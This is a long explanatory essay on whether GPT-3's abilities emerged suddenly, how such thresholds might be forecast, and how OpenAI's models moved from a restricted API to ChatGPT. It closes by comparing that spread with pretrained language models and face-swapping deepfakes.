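Scores on TriviaQA rise by 6 to 14 points with each increase in model size. Accuracy on two-digit addition hardly improves across the six smallest models, then gains 44 points when the model roughly doubles in size. Three-digit addition improves sharply somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained no model in that range, so nobody knows whether the ability arrived suddenly or grew steadily over the thirteenfold increase.

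With no examples, the full GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right, more than the 13-billion-parameter model got with 50 examples. The jump was therefore not only in how well the model used examples.

### The case for emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases from five families of models. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. The broadest example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as history and law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. A forecaster who extrapolated from the small models would have predicted that the large ones would also do no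 better than guessing.

WiC, a word-meaning task on which GPT-3 scored at chance, is a good example of how such a forecast goes wrong. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's left-to-right design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Their diagnosis was reasonable, but more of the same training was enough to beat chance. PaLM, a Google model that also reads from left to right, did so once it reached 540 billion parameters.

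The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On one arithmetic benchmark, performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower the size at which an ability appears. A later model, LLaMA-13B, beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to more training text and better filtering. Some abilities had not appeared even in the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models when Wei and colleagues wrote. Those models still performed at chance on dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks.

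### Scores that hide gradual gains

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed that abilities emerge suddenly. They argue that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure, which can turn a smooth improvement in a model's outputs into a sudden rise in its score.

For example, suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the researcher counts the answer only when every digit is right, the score is *p*⁵.

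| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

Raising accuracy per digit from 20% to 50% is a large gain in skill, but it leaves the score on whole answers near zero, while a gain half as large, from 80% to 95%, adds 44 points. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that such a curve looks like a jump when a researcher has only a few models to test.

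Scores can also jump without any multiplication. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a quantity that changes gradually with model size while the researcher records only whether it has passed a cut-off. Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice question has a probability of 20% in a small model, 28% in a medium one and 36% in a large one, while the most likely wrong option stays at 30%. The small and medium models get no credit, and the large one gets full credit.

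*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. For GPT-3's arithmetic, they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, which gives credit for near misses. This measure can also give credit for large errors, since 9,345 differs from 1,345 by only one digit but is off by 8,000.

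The need to get every digit right explains only part of GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition, because the answers are short. If the answer has two digits, the accuracy per digit is the square root of the score, which gives 34% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters and 74% for the one with 13 billion. Many of the sums run to three digits, for which the cube root gives 49% and 82%. A large jump remains in both cases. It might still disappear under a finer measure, because each digit is scored as either right or wrong, and the probability of the right digit may have risen more smoothly.

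Multiplying per-digit accuracy also doesn't explain the drop from short sums to long ones. GPT-3's 80.2% on three-digit addition implies about 93% accuracy per digit. At that rate it should have solved about 70% of five-digit sums, but it solved about 10%. So GPT-3 was less accurate per digit on longer sums, perhaps because of carrying.

### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They conceded that scoring answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and said the same may apply to multi-step problems. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was already improving in models that scored close to chance. But they called this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only picks one option and so improvements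 don't compound.

Du and colleagues tested the objection by training over 30 models and comparing their scores with their training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. (Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%.) Loss is a better basis for comparison than size because a small model with a lot of training can match a larger one with less. They trained the models, which had 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

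On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. These four differ in language and answer format, so it is surprising that they share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that they are harder than the other eight.

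They then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, in the version that adds up the squared errors over all four options, improved earlier, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers, not because they got better at identifying the right ones. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models' scores only fell towards 0.75 before the threshold.

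This is strong evidence that some thresholds are not artefacts of scoring. The figure of 2.2 does not apply to other models, however, because loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) also found that a jump remained on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they measured the probability of the right answer.

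More evidence comes from tracking single models during training. Induction heads, the components that complete repeated patterns, form abruptly. "Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models" reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unknown which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

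"From Approximation to Emergence" proposes that a claimed jump should hold up under four checks: using other measures, scoring easy and hard questions separately, trying other prompts, and examining the mechanism. GPT-3's two-digit addition does fairly well on the prompt check, since the full model leads by a wide margin with or without examples. It only partly passes the check on measures, and the published scores don't show the mechanism. GPT-3 probably did cross a threshold in arithmetic, but on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper it beat the next smaller model by about as much as one would have guessed.

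### When a gain in skill becomes a gain in use

To predict when non-specialists will succeed with a technique, a forecaster has to consider a different threshold, the point at which the technique becomes worth using. This threshold can be abrupt even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, for the same reason that exact-match scores can jump.

Suppose the bank wants a model to handle a complaint from start to finish in 20 steps, such as finding the account, looking up the charge and checking the refund rules. One wrong step spoils the result, so if each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*²⁰.

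| Reliability per step | Errors | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 step in 20 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 step in 100 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1 step in 1,000 | 98% |

Between the first two rows, the share of complaints that the model handles correctly for the bank more than doubles, although a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only four points, which most readers would think minor. The next gain, of less than one point per step, cuts failures from 18% to 2%, which may decide whether somebody has to check every case.

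Real tasks rarely fit this formula exactly. Errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, so more of the other cases are free of errors than the formula predicts. People and models also catch some of their mistakes. If they caught and fixed half, a 95% success rate per step would rise to 97.5%, and the whole task would succeed 60% of the time instead of 36%. Adding a way to check the work can therefore increase usefulness as much as improving the model.

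Short tasks have a threshold of this kind too. Suppose, using invented times, that the complaints manager needs 20 seconds to sort a complaint by hand, 10 seconds to check a topic the model suggests, and another 20 to replace a wrong one. If the model is right a fraction *a* of the time, she spends 10 + 20 × (1 − *a*) seconds on each complaint. She loses two seconds at 40% accuracy, breaks even at 50%, and saves eight seconds at 90%. She would ignore the model at 40% and adopt it at 90%, even if its accuracy rose smoothly between the two.

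The right measure depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Partial credit is a fairer measure of what a model has learned. But the score that changes abruptly is the relevant one for predicting what somebody can do with the model, since an answer that is nearly right may be worthless to them. Snell and colleagues similarly note that the measure people care about in practice may itself be discontinuous.

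GPT-3's sharpest jump was in adding two-digit numbers, which had little practical value because calculators already do it. The abilities more likely to attract users improved gradually. For example, people's accuracy at telling the models' news articles from human ones fell unevenly from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for the largest. A writer of short news items might have found only the largest model good enough. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, compares the surprise at the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's later chatbot, to a phase transition such as water freezing. Because that surprise came from people trying a product, it is evidence of a threshold in usefulness, not of a jump in any model's score.

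### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Researchers can predict training loss well. Once models do better than chance on a task, researchers can often predict the scores of later models too. Snell and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI did this using models trained with a thousandth of the computation. It is much harder to predict when models will start to succeed at a task that every current model fails.

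*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines why abilities are hard to predict even though loss is predictable, and attributes part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. Whether a model gets credit on these tests depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one, so forecasting the probability of the right option alone is not enough to predict its score.

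Tasks also differ in how scores change with model size. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes some tasks on which larger models do worse, some on which scores rise and then fall, and some with no trend. Realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental set-up could alter the shape of the curve, so a formula fitted under one set of conditions might not hold under another. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) aims to improve predictions by replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that is given more information about each model. It still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge, even with carefully chosen measures.

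An obvious way to predict a jump in a score is to find a continuous measure that improves earlier. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing this by fitting a curve to the continuous measure in models below the threshold, using it to predict the model size at which the score should rise sharply, and comparing that prediction with the observed jump. The approach may not work, because on Wei and colleagues' six tasks the continuous measure improved early but they could not use it to predict when the scores would rise.

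Du and colleagues' results suggest another approach. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* according to

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)^*α*

where *L*∞ is a floor that no size can get below, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants fitted to existing models. If an ability appears at a loss of *η*, the size needed is

*N* = *N*₀ × (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

A forecaster has to know the threshold *η* in advance, but Du and colleagues found theirs only by training models that crossed it. They also warn that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

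Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate the threshold in advance. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, those with higher loss, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold to even weaker models.

1. Take a series of models that all fail the task when prompted. Snapshots of one model at different points in its training will do.
2. Fine-tune copies of each on different amounts of data for the task, down to a few hundred examples.
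3. For each amount of data *D*, find the loss *E* at which scores begin to rise, and fit the curve *E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*, where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants.
4. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that fit into a prompt. The loss there is the forecast for few-shot prompting.

They tried this with OpenLLaMA, a family of freely available models, on four benchmarks: MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and grammar judgements. They fitted the curve to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four when prompted, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Every forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss.

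They then removed the later snapshots to see how early the forecast would have worked. The first model to succeed at MMLU was trained with 4.3 times as much computation as the best model the forecast needed. The ratio was 3.9 for mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, the forecast would give about a year's warning for MMLU and less than six months for common sense.

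Snell and colleagues also tried a harder test, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, scored only 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta had gone on training larger models on the same data. Nobody could check this, because no such model existed. These forecasts are sensitive to small errors in loss. The predicted loss was only about 0.15 lower than the existing model's, but reaching it would have taken a model more than four times as large. An error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, could therefore put the predicted size off by a factor of two or more.

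Larger models had already succeeded on all four benchmarks, so the tests could not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also needs fine-tuning data for the task, and Snell and colleagues doubt that it will work as well for jobs that combine many skills.

Even so, of the methods discussed here, theirs comes closest to measuring what the argument from precedent assumes. It starts from a task that a specialist can get a model to do by fine-tuning and estimates how much better the model must become before a prompt is enough. It would not have predicted far enough ahead for GPT-3. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the full model used about 13 times as much training computation as the 13-billion-parameter model, while the method's best result was a prediction across a 4.3-fold increase.

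## From a restricted service to general use

Thirty months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot through which most of the public first used OpenAI's language models. Most of the steps in between changed who could use a model more than what it could do.

| Date | Event | Months after the paper | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | 0 | OpenAI's own staff |
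| 11 June 2020 | Private beta of the API | Under 1 | Companies and researchers OpenAI approved |
| 25 March 2021 | OpenAI counts over 300 applications | 10 | Approved developers, and their products' customers |
| 18 November 2021 | End of the waitlist | 18 | Any developer in a supported country |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default | 20 | The same people, mostly without needing examples |
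| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | 30 | People with a web browser and a free account |

### Renting the model

About two weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI (2020) announced an API (application programming interface), through which other people's software could send GPT-3 a text over the internet and receive a continuation. OpenAI's computers ran the model, so users no longer needed the hardware to run it. The company gave several reasons for not publishing the model. It wanted the revenue, and few organisations could have afforded to run so large a model. It could also cut off anyone who misused the service, which would be impossible once other people had copies of the model.

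Developers could now use few-shot prompting, but only with OpenAI's permission. They had to apply for access and submit any product they built for review before launch. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky the product was and how open-ended it was. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), most early users came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards the company's own contacts. The bank with the complaints to sort would no longer have needed a machine learning specialist, but it would have needed a programmer and a place on that waitlist.

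OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an output of 4.5 billion words a day. One application, Viable, did something close to the bank's job: it picked out themes in surveys and help-desk messages and summarised them for managers, who never had to write a prompt. OpenAI also said that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering. It didn't say how many, and it was promoting a product, so this is weak evidence of how easily beginners succeeded.

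In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries, saying that better safeguards, such as a free filter for harmful text, had made this possible. It still reviewed products before launch and banned some content, including political campaigning and adult material. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) reported that users paid according to how much they used the service. A complaints manager could now open the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts, and paste in her examples without writing any code. But OpenAI had built the page for developers, and she would have had to know that the model worked better with examples.

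### Training GPT-3 to follow instructions

Plain requests often failed with GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example in which GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, replied with similar requests, such as "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." GPT-3 was continuing a text, and on a web page such a request might well be part of a list. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Few-shot examples avoided the problem by making the desired answer the natural continuation.

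Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to respond to the request itself. They called the result InstructGPT and produced it as follows.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from users of the API. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the models' answers, between four and nine at a time, from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives an answer a score *r* for how much a person would like it.
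3. GPT-3 then answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever had scored well. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its state after the first round of fine-tuning, since it might otherwise have found odd answers that the reward model overrated.

The reward model turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability:

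*P*(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. Rankings collect these choices efficiently, because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Contractors compared InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training, and they preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a fairer chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text with examples that would get it to follow instructions, and they used the text that the reward model scored highest. With that text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 did better, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT's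 answers 71% of the time.

The formula converts a preference of 85% to a lead of about 1.7 points and a preference of 71% to a lead of about 0.9, so the extra prompt, which took an expert an hour of work, closed roughly half the gap between the two models. InstructGPT users got the whole improvement by typing a plain request.

This training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI's explanation was that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. That agrees with the experiments by Min and colleagues, in which examples mostly helped a model select something it had already learned.

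The judges were paid contractors who had to guess what each customer had wanted, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Still, Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Someone who followed only the benchmarks could have missed this advance. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some of them, including two reading comprehension tests. After the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in, it caught up on some but still trailed on a few. Benchmarks also covered little of what people used the API for. In a large sample of customers' prompts, 46% were for writing new text and 3.5% were for classification, the bank's task.

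InstructGPT is itself a fine-tuned model, which complicates the usual account that prompting replaced fine-tuning. OpenAI's specialists and contractors did the fine-tuning once for all users, whereas the bank's specialist would have done it for one task. An early version had been available on the API since January 2021, a year before OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default.

### A free chat window

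ChatGPT introduced few new methods. OpenAI (2022) made it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. It used InstructGPT's procedure but added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines. The conversational format let people ask follow-up questions, so a poor first prompt mattered less. OpenAI made the chatbot available for free on a web page.

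In November 2021, the API had tens of thousands of developers. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch. The first figure leaves out the customers of the developers' products, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

A sudden gain in capability doesn't explain it either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had had the model for about ten months and that he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot with it, according to Tech Monitor. OpenAI's rules may partly explain why nobody did so successfully. In 2020 it had singled out open-ended applications, which produce large amounts of text from any prompt, as especially easy to misuse. A general chatbot fits that description, so a developer who built one risked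 having OpenAI reject it.

Price was another obstacle. Altman put the computing cost of ChatGPT at a few cents per chat. At three cents each, ten chats a month for 100 million people would cost $30 million a month. OpenAI could choose to absorb that cost, but a small company that paid OpenAI for every word could hardly have offered the same service for free.

The Playground offers a rough comparison with ChatGPT. For a year before ChatGPT's release, people in supported countries could sign up and type requests to a similar model on a web page, without programming, but it attracted far fewer users. ChatGPT differed in its price, its conversational design and its intended audience, the general public. Because all of these changed on the same day, nobody can say how much each contributed. Capability still mattered, because the GPT-3 of 2020 would have disappointed people in any chat window if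 it had responded to their requests by writing more requests. Instruction training made a mass product possible, and the price and interface then strongly influenced when large numbers of people began using one.

The timing also depended on OpenAI's rivals. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an email from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that came out in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit. Writing to the board on 1 October 2022, Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI had presented restricted access as the safer course.

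Suppose someone had predicted in May 2020 that GPT-3's technique would be "for everybody" within two years. If that meant available in many countries, the forecast came true. If it meant usable without training, the forecast arguably came true, since the default model had followed plain instructions for four months by the deadline, but settling the point would have required a trial with beginners. If it meant widely used, the forecast failed, because wide use came only with ChatGPT, six months after the deadline. Even then, people mostly picked up the habit of typing a request. Few-shot prompting in the strict sense, with worked examples, had already become less necessary.

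### Prompt writing as a passing specialism

In 2020 and 2021, getting good work out of GPT-3 took some knowledge. Users had to treat the prompt as the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. They also had to choose typical examples, balance their labels and watch their order, which Zhao and colleagues found could greatly change accuracy. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen thought that even OpenAI had prompted GPT-3 badly, which lowered its published scores. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, thought that published few-shot scores were too high. Both may be right, because a better prompt could have raised GPT-3's scores, but an ordinary user with five examples had little chance of finding it.

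Abran Maldonado of Create Labs, who worked with many first-time developers, said in OpenAI's March 2021 announcement that technical experience was no longer a barrier and that the most successful newcomers were "great communicators". On this view, prompt writing might have become a lasting craft for people who are good with words.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was making much of the craft unnecessary. The same announcement describes a library of ready-made prompts and a classification service. For each new text, the service found the most similar texts among a customer's labelled examples and added them to the prompt automatically. Instruction training later removed most of the need for examples. Neither expectation came with a date or a measure, so nobody can grade them strictly. But much of an expert's knowledge in 2020 was about how to get around GPT-3's tendency to continue a text instead of answering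 it, and that knowledge lost most of its value within two years.

Wording still mattered when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI warned that the model might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly. Rephrasing a question takes much less expertise than choosing and ordering 32 examples, though the user has to suspect that the first reply was wrong.

More recent research suggests that the value of a careful prompt depends on the task. In the 2025 study of South Slavic languages, a bare instruction was usually enough for judging sentiment but not for sorting texts into topics. A complaints manager today would similarly have to explain where "managing an account" ends and "problems with charges" begins, which requires knowing the bank more than knowing language models. Software applies the newer methods for choosing examples, so they are more useful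 to developers than to office workers.

None of this research compares skilled with unskilled users, so it leaves open how much prompting skill is worth to a person in 2026.

### What people expected

The forecaster who guessed the size of GPT-3's training data in March 2019 also expected the model to appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and he was right on both counts. The range was wide, but even its lower end was more than 60 times the size of GPT-2. He wrongly expected that the public would not hear of the model until 2021 and that it would turn text into pictures. When he reviewed his guesses in May 2020, another commenter replied that he had tied them too closely to one company's plans. A better forecast would have named a result, such as news articles of human quality, and left open which project would produce it. None of his six questions was about who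 would be able to use the model.

Other readers of the paper that month mostly discussed what GPT-3 was. One asked why it needed 50 examples of addition to work out that it should add. Another thought it looked more like a broad and flexible service than a step towards general intelligence. One sceptic proposed a more modest summary, that a model learns many language tasks while it learns to predict text, and that examples are a way to query them. For ordinary tasks, later evidence has largely supported this reading. This did not make GPT-3 less useful, because a person who wants a text translated does not need the model to have learned French from the examples.

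Gwern had expected the gains from larger models to shrink by the time they reached about 100 billion parameters, and he was surprised when this did not happen. By his account, researchers at first gave the GPT-3 paper little attention, and the public took notice only after OpenAI let some people try the model. He knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that such abilities would appear at GPT-3's size.

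His own forecasts are more specific than most, but few of them can be graded strictly:

- He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. He gave no date or probability. In October 2025 he added a note to a later passage, which asks whether GPT-3 would set off such a race, and answered "Roughly, yes."
- He expected many benchmarks, such as the pronoun test Winogrande, to fall by the time models had 10 trillion parameters. This names a size but no year.
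- He calculated how far prediction error would drop if a successor used about a thousand times as much computation. That is a number somebody could check, but he said he did not know what abilities would come with it.

The essay's one precisely dated statement is that no other model of GPT-3's type had exceeded 17 billion parameters by 26 October 2020. This described the situation at the time and was not a forecast.

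Gwern criticised the sceptics more harshly, writing that eminent researchers had routinely predicted in the mid-2010s that progress would stall, that they had been wrong, and that few had admitted it. He also complained that such critics avoid numerical predictions that could be proved false. His essay is not a fair record of how often they were wrong, because he opposed them and summarised their views without listing dated claims. Of all these people, the commenter who wrote down his guesses in 2019 came closest to making forecasts that others could grade.

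OpenAI's staff did not foresee ChatGPT's success even when they had the finished model. Willison (2025) cites a *Forbes* report that the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 in favour of products for particular fields, and returned to it in November after those products failed to catch on internally. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told *Forbes* that nobody at the company thought it was really useful. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the team had not wanted to present it as a big fundamental advance. Altman later said that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT should have been predictable. That may be true of the technology, but the company misjudged how many people would want it.

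In November 2025, OpenAI reported about 800 million users, or roughly one in ten people worldwide. This shows that people use the technology widely, but not how many of them get good results.

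## Other techniques that passed from specialists to general use

One company's decisions set much of GPT-3's timetable, so it may be a poor guide to how long such changes usually take. This section compares it with five other techniques: fine-tuning pretrained language models, swapping faces in video, generating pictures from text, getting models to reason step by step, and editing genes. For each technique, it describes the skill required at first, what removed that requirement, how long each stage of availability took, and what people had predicted.

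All five are on the list because they spread, and the list leaves out techniques that stalled, so it gives no base rate.

### Pretrained language models

Before 2018, a specialist who wanted a neural network to sort complaints usually started from word vectors. Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The specialist downloaded these lists, used them as the network's first layer, and trained the other layers from scratch on labelled complaints. The word "charge" has the same numbers in "a charge on my account" and "the person in charge", so the rest of the network had to learn the difference from the labelled complaints.

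In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, a method that pretrains the whole network:

1. Train a network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles.
2. Continue this training on unlabelled text of the kind the user cares about, such as complaints.
3. Fine-tune the network on labelled examples, as later with BERT.

In one test of ULMFiT, a 2018 method for fine-tuning a pretrained language model, 100 labelled examples were enough to match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. Two similar systems, ELMo from the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAI's first GPT model, followed within months.

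In July 2018, before BERT existed, Ruder made a forecast about natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling text. In The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, he called it "very likely that in a year's time NLP practitioners will download pretrained language models" for their own work instead of word vectors. His forecast was about specialists. He mentioned that the new models could do some tasks zero-shot, but he made no prediction about prompts or the public.

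Ruder based his own prediction on a precedent from computer vision. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers published in 2009. In 2012 a deep neural network did 41% better than its nearest competitor in the ImageNet contest, and researchers soon found that they could fine-tune networks trained on ImageNet for other tasks with very few examples. By 2018 most computer vision projects started this way, and Ruder expected language models to play the same part for text.

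His argument has the same form as the one from GPT-3, but he also gave a reason why the method should carry over. Just as a network that classifies photographs has to learn edges, then shapes, then objects, a network that predicts the next word well has to learn grammar, meaning and some facts about the world. He could also say where the training data would come from, since any text will do and nobody has to label it. Finally, the three new systems had already produced results, in many cases 10 to 20% better than the best earlier ones.

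The forecast did well. BERT appeared in October 2018, and Google published its code and parameters within weeks. Fine-tuning it took a few hours on one graphics processor. By June 2019, a Microsoft system derived from BERT had beaten the human scores on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In his review of 2018, *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018), Ruder called pretrained language models probably the field's most significant trend. He also noted that models had solved a new test of common sense "unexpectedly quickly".

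If "very likely" means 90% and the forecast is judged correct, its Brier score is 0.01. But Ruder never said how many practitioners had to switch, and companies had a reason to keep using word vectors, which were cheap and ran on ordinary computers. If the forecast required a majority to switch and most had not done so by July 2019, the score would be 0.81. Judging the forecast correct seems fairer, because by the deadline a practitioner starting a new project could get the better model for free and had good reason to choose it.

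The forecast was also easier to make than it may sound, because NLP practitioners already knew how to train networks and were used to downloading pretrained parameters as a starting point. They had to download a different file and learn a somewhat different procedure.

Fine-tuning never became usable without specialist training, but it still reached non-specialists through products. In October 2019, 21 months after ULMFiT was published, Google began using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Most of the people who benefited had never heard of either model.

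### Face-swapped video

Deepfakes, originally videos in which software replaced one person's face with another's, have been around since 2017, according to PetaPixel's *Deepfake AI Tool Lets You Become Anyone in a Video Call* (2024). The early programs trained a network on many pictures of both people. An encoder learned to reduce each face to a description of its expression, angle and lighting, and two decoders each learned to draw one of the people from such a description. To swap the faces, the user passed the description of one person's face to the other person's decoder. Each new pair of people required new pictures and new training, which often took days, and someone then had to fix visible mistakes by hand.

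Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, made some of the most convincing early deepfakes. On 18 September 2019, he told a conference at MIT that easy tools for making perfect deepfakes were two to three years away. Two days later, he told CNBC that ordinary people would be able to make "perfectly real" ones in six to twelve months, or by 20 September 2020 at the latest. USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From ‘Perfectly Real’ Deepfakes* (2019) confirms the date of the broadcast.

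Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer* reports that when CNBC asked Li what had changed, he said he had needed to "recalibrate". He cited the growing research on deepfakes and the popularity of Zao, a Chinese app that put a user's face into scenes from films and television. He told the radio station WBUR, in *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected*, that Zao needed only one picture, gave very convincing results and was "highly accessible to anyone".

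These are weak reasons for cutting the estimate by more than half. Zao came out on 30 August and topped China's iOS download chart that weekend, so Li could have taken it into account before he spoke at MIT. Its popularity was evidence that people could get a face-swapping tool and wanted one, but it was weak evidence of how soon the results would be flawless. Li himself pointed out that Zao worked only with clips its makers had chosen, and a developer can prepare a fixed set of clips in advance. Li's own demonstration at MIT, a fake Vladimir Putin, was visibly manipulated, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfectly real’ deepfake videos likely publicly accessible within six months*.

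The forecast combines several claims, and they fared differently.

**Obtainable.** This was true before Li spoke. Free face-swapping programs had been circulating since early 2018.

Some face-swapping was also already possible without training, because anyone with a phone could use the app Zao on its preset clips. Getting a good result with a video of the user's own choice still took skill.

The prediction that everyday people would be able to make perfectly real deepfakes within twelve months was false. The best evidence comes from the fake Tom Cruise clips that went viral on TikTok in early 2021, about five months after the deadline. Michigan Public's *Slick Tom Cruise Deepfakes Signal That Near Flawless Forgeries May Be Here* (2021) reports how Chris Ume, a visual effects artist, made them. He spent about two months training a model on footage of Cruise with high-end graphics processors,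 hired an actor who looks like Cruise, and then spent weeks removing glitches from each clip. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, still noticed that the pupils were distorted. Ume said that people could not do the same at home at the click of a button.

Li's earlier estimate, which ran to September 2022, was probably too short as well. In August 2024, nearly five years after his forecast, a free program called Deep-Live-Cam could put a face from one photograph onto live webcam video. One user said it took him five minutes to install. But PetaPixel mentioned possible flaws in the results, and TechSpot (2024) called the results "not flawless".

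Deep-Live-Cam removes the need for skill by using a model already trained to swap faces in general. The user supplies a single photograph instead of training a model, just as a GPT-3 user can supply an example instead of training the model again.

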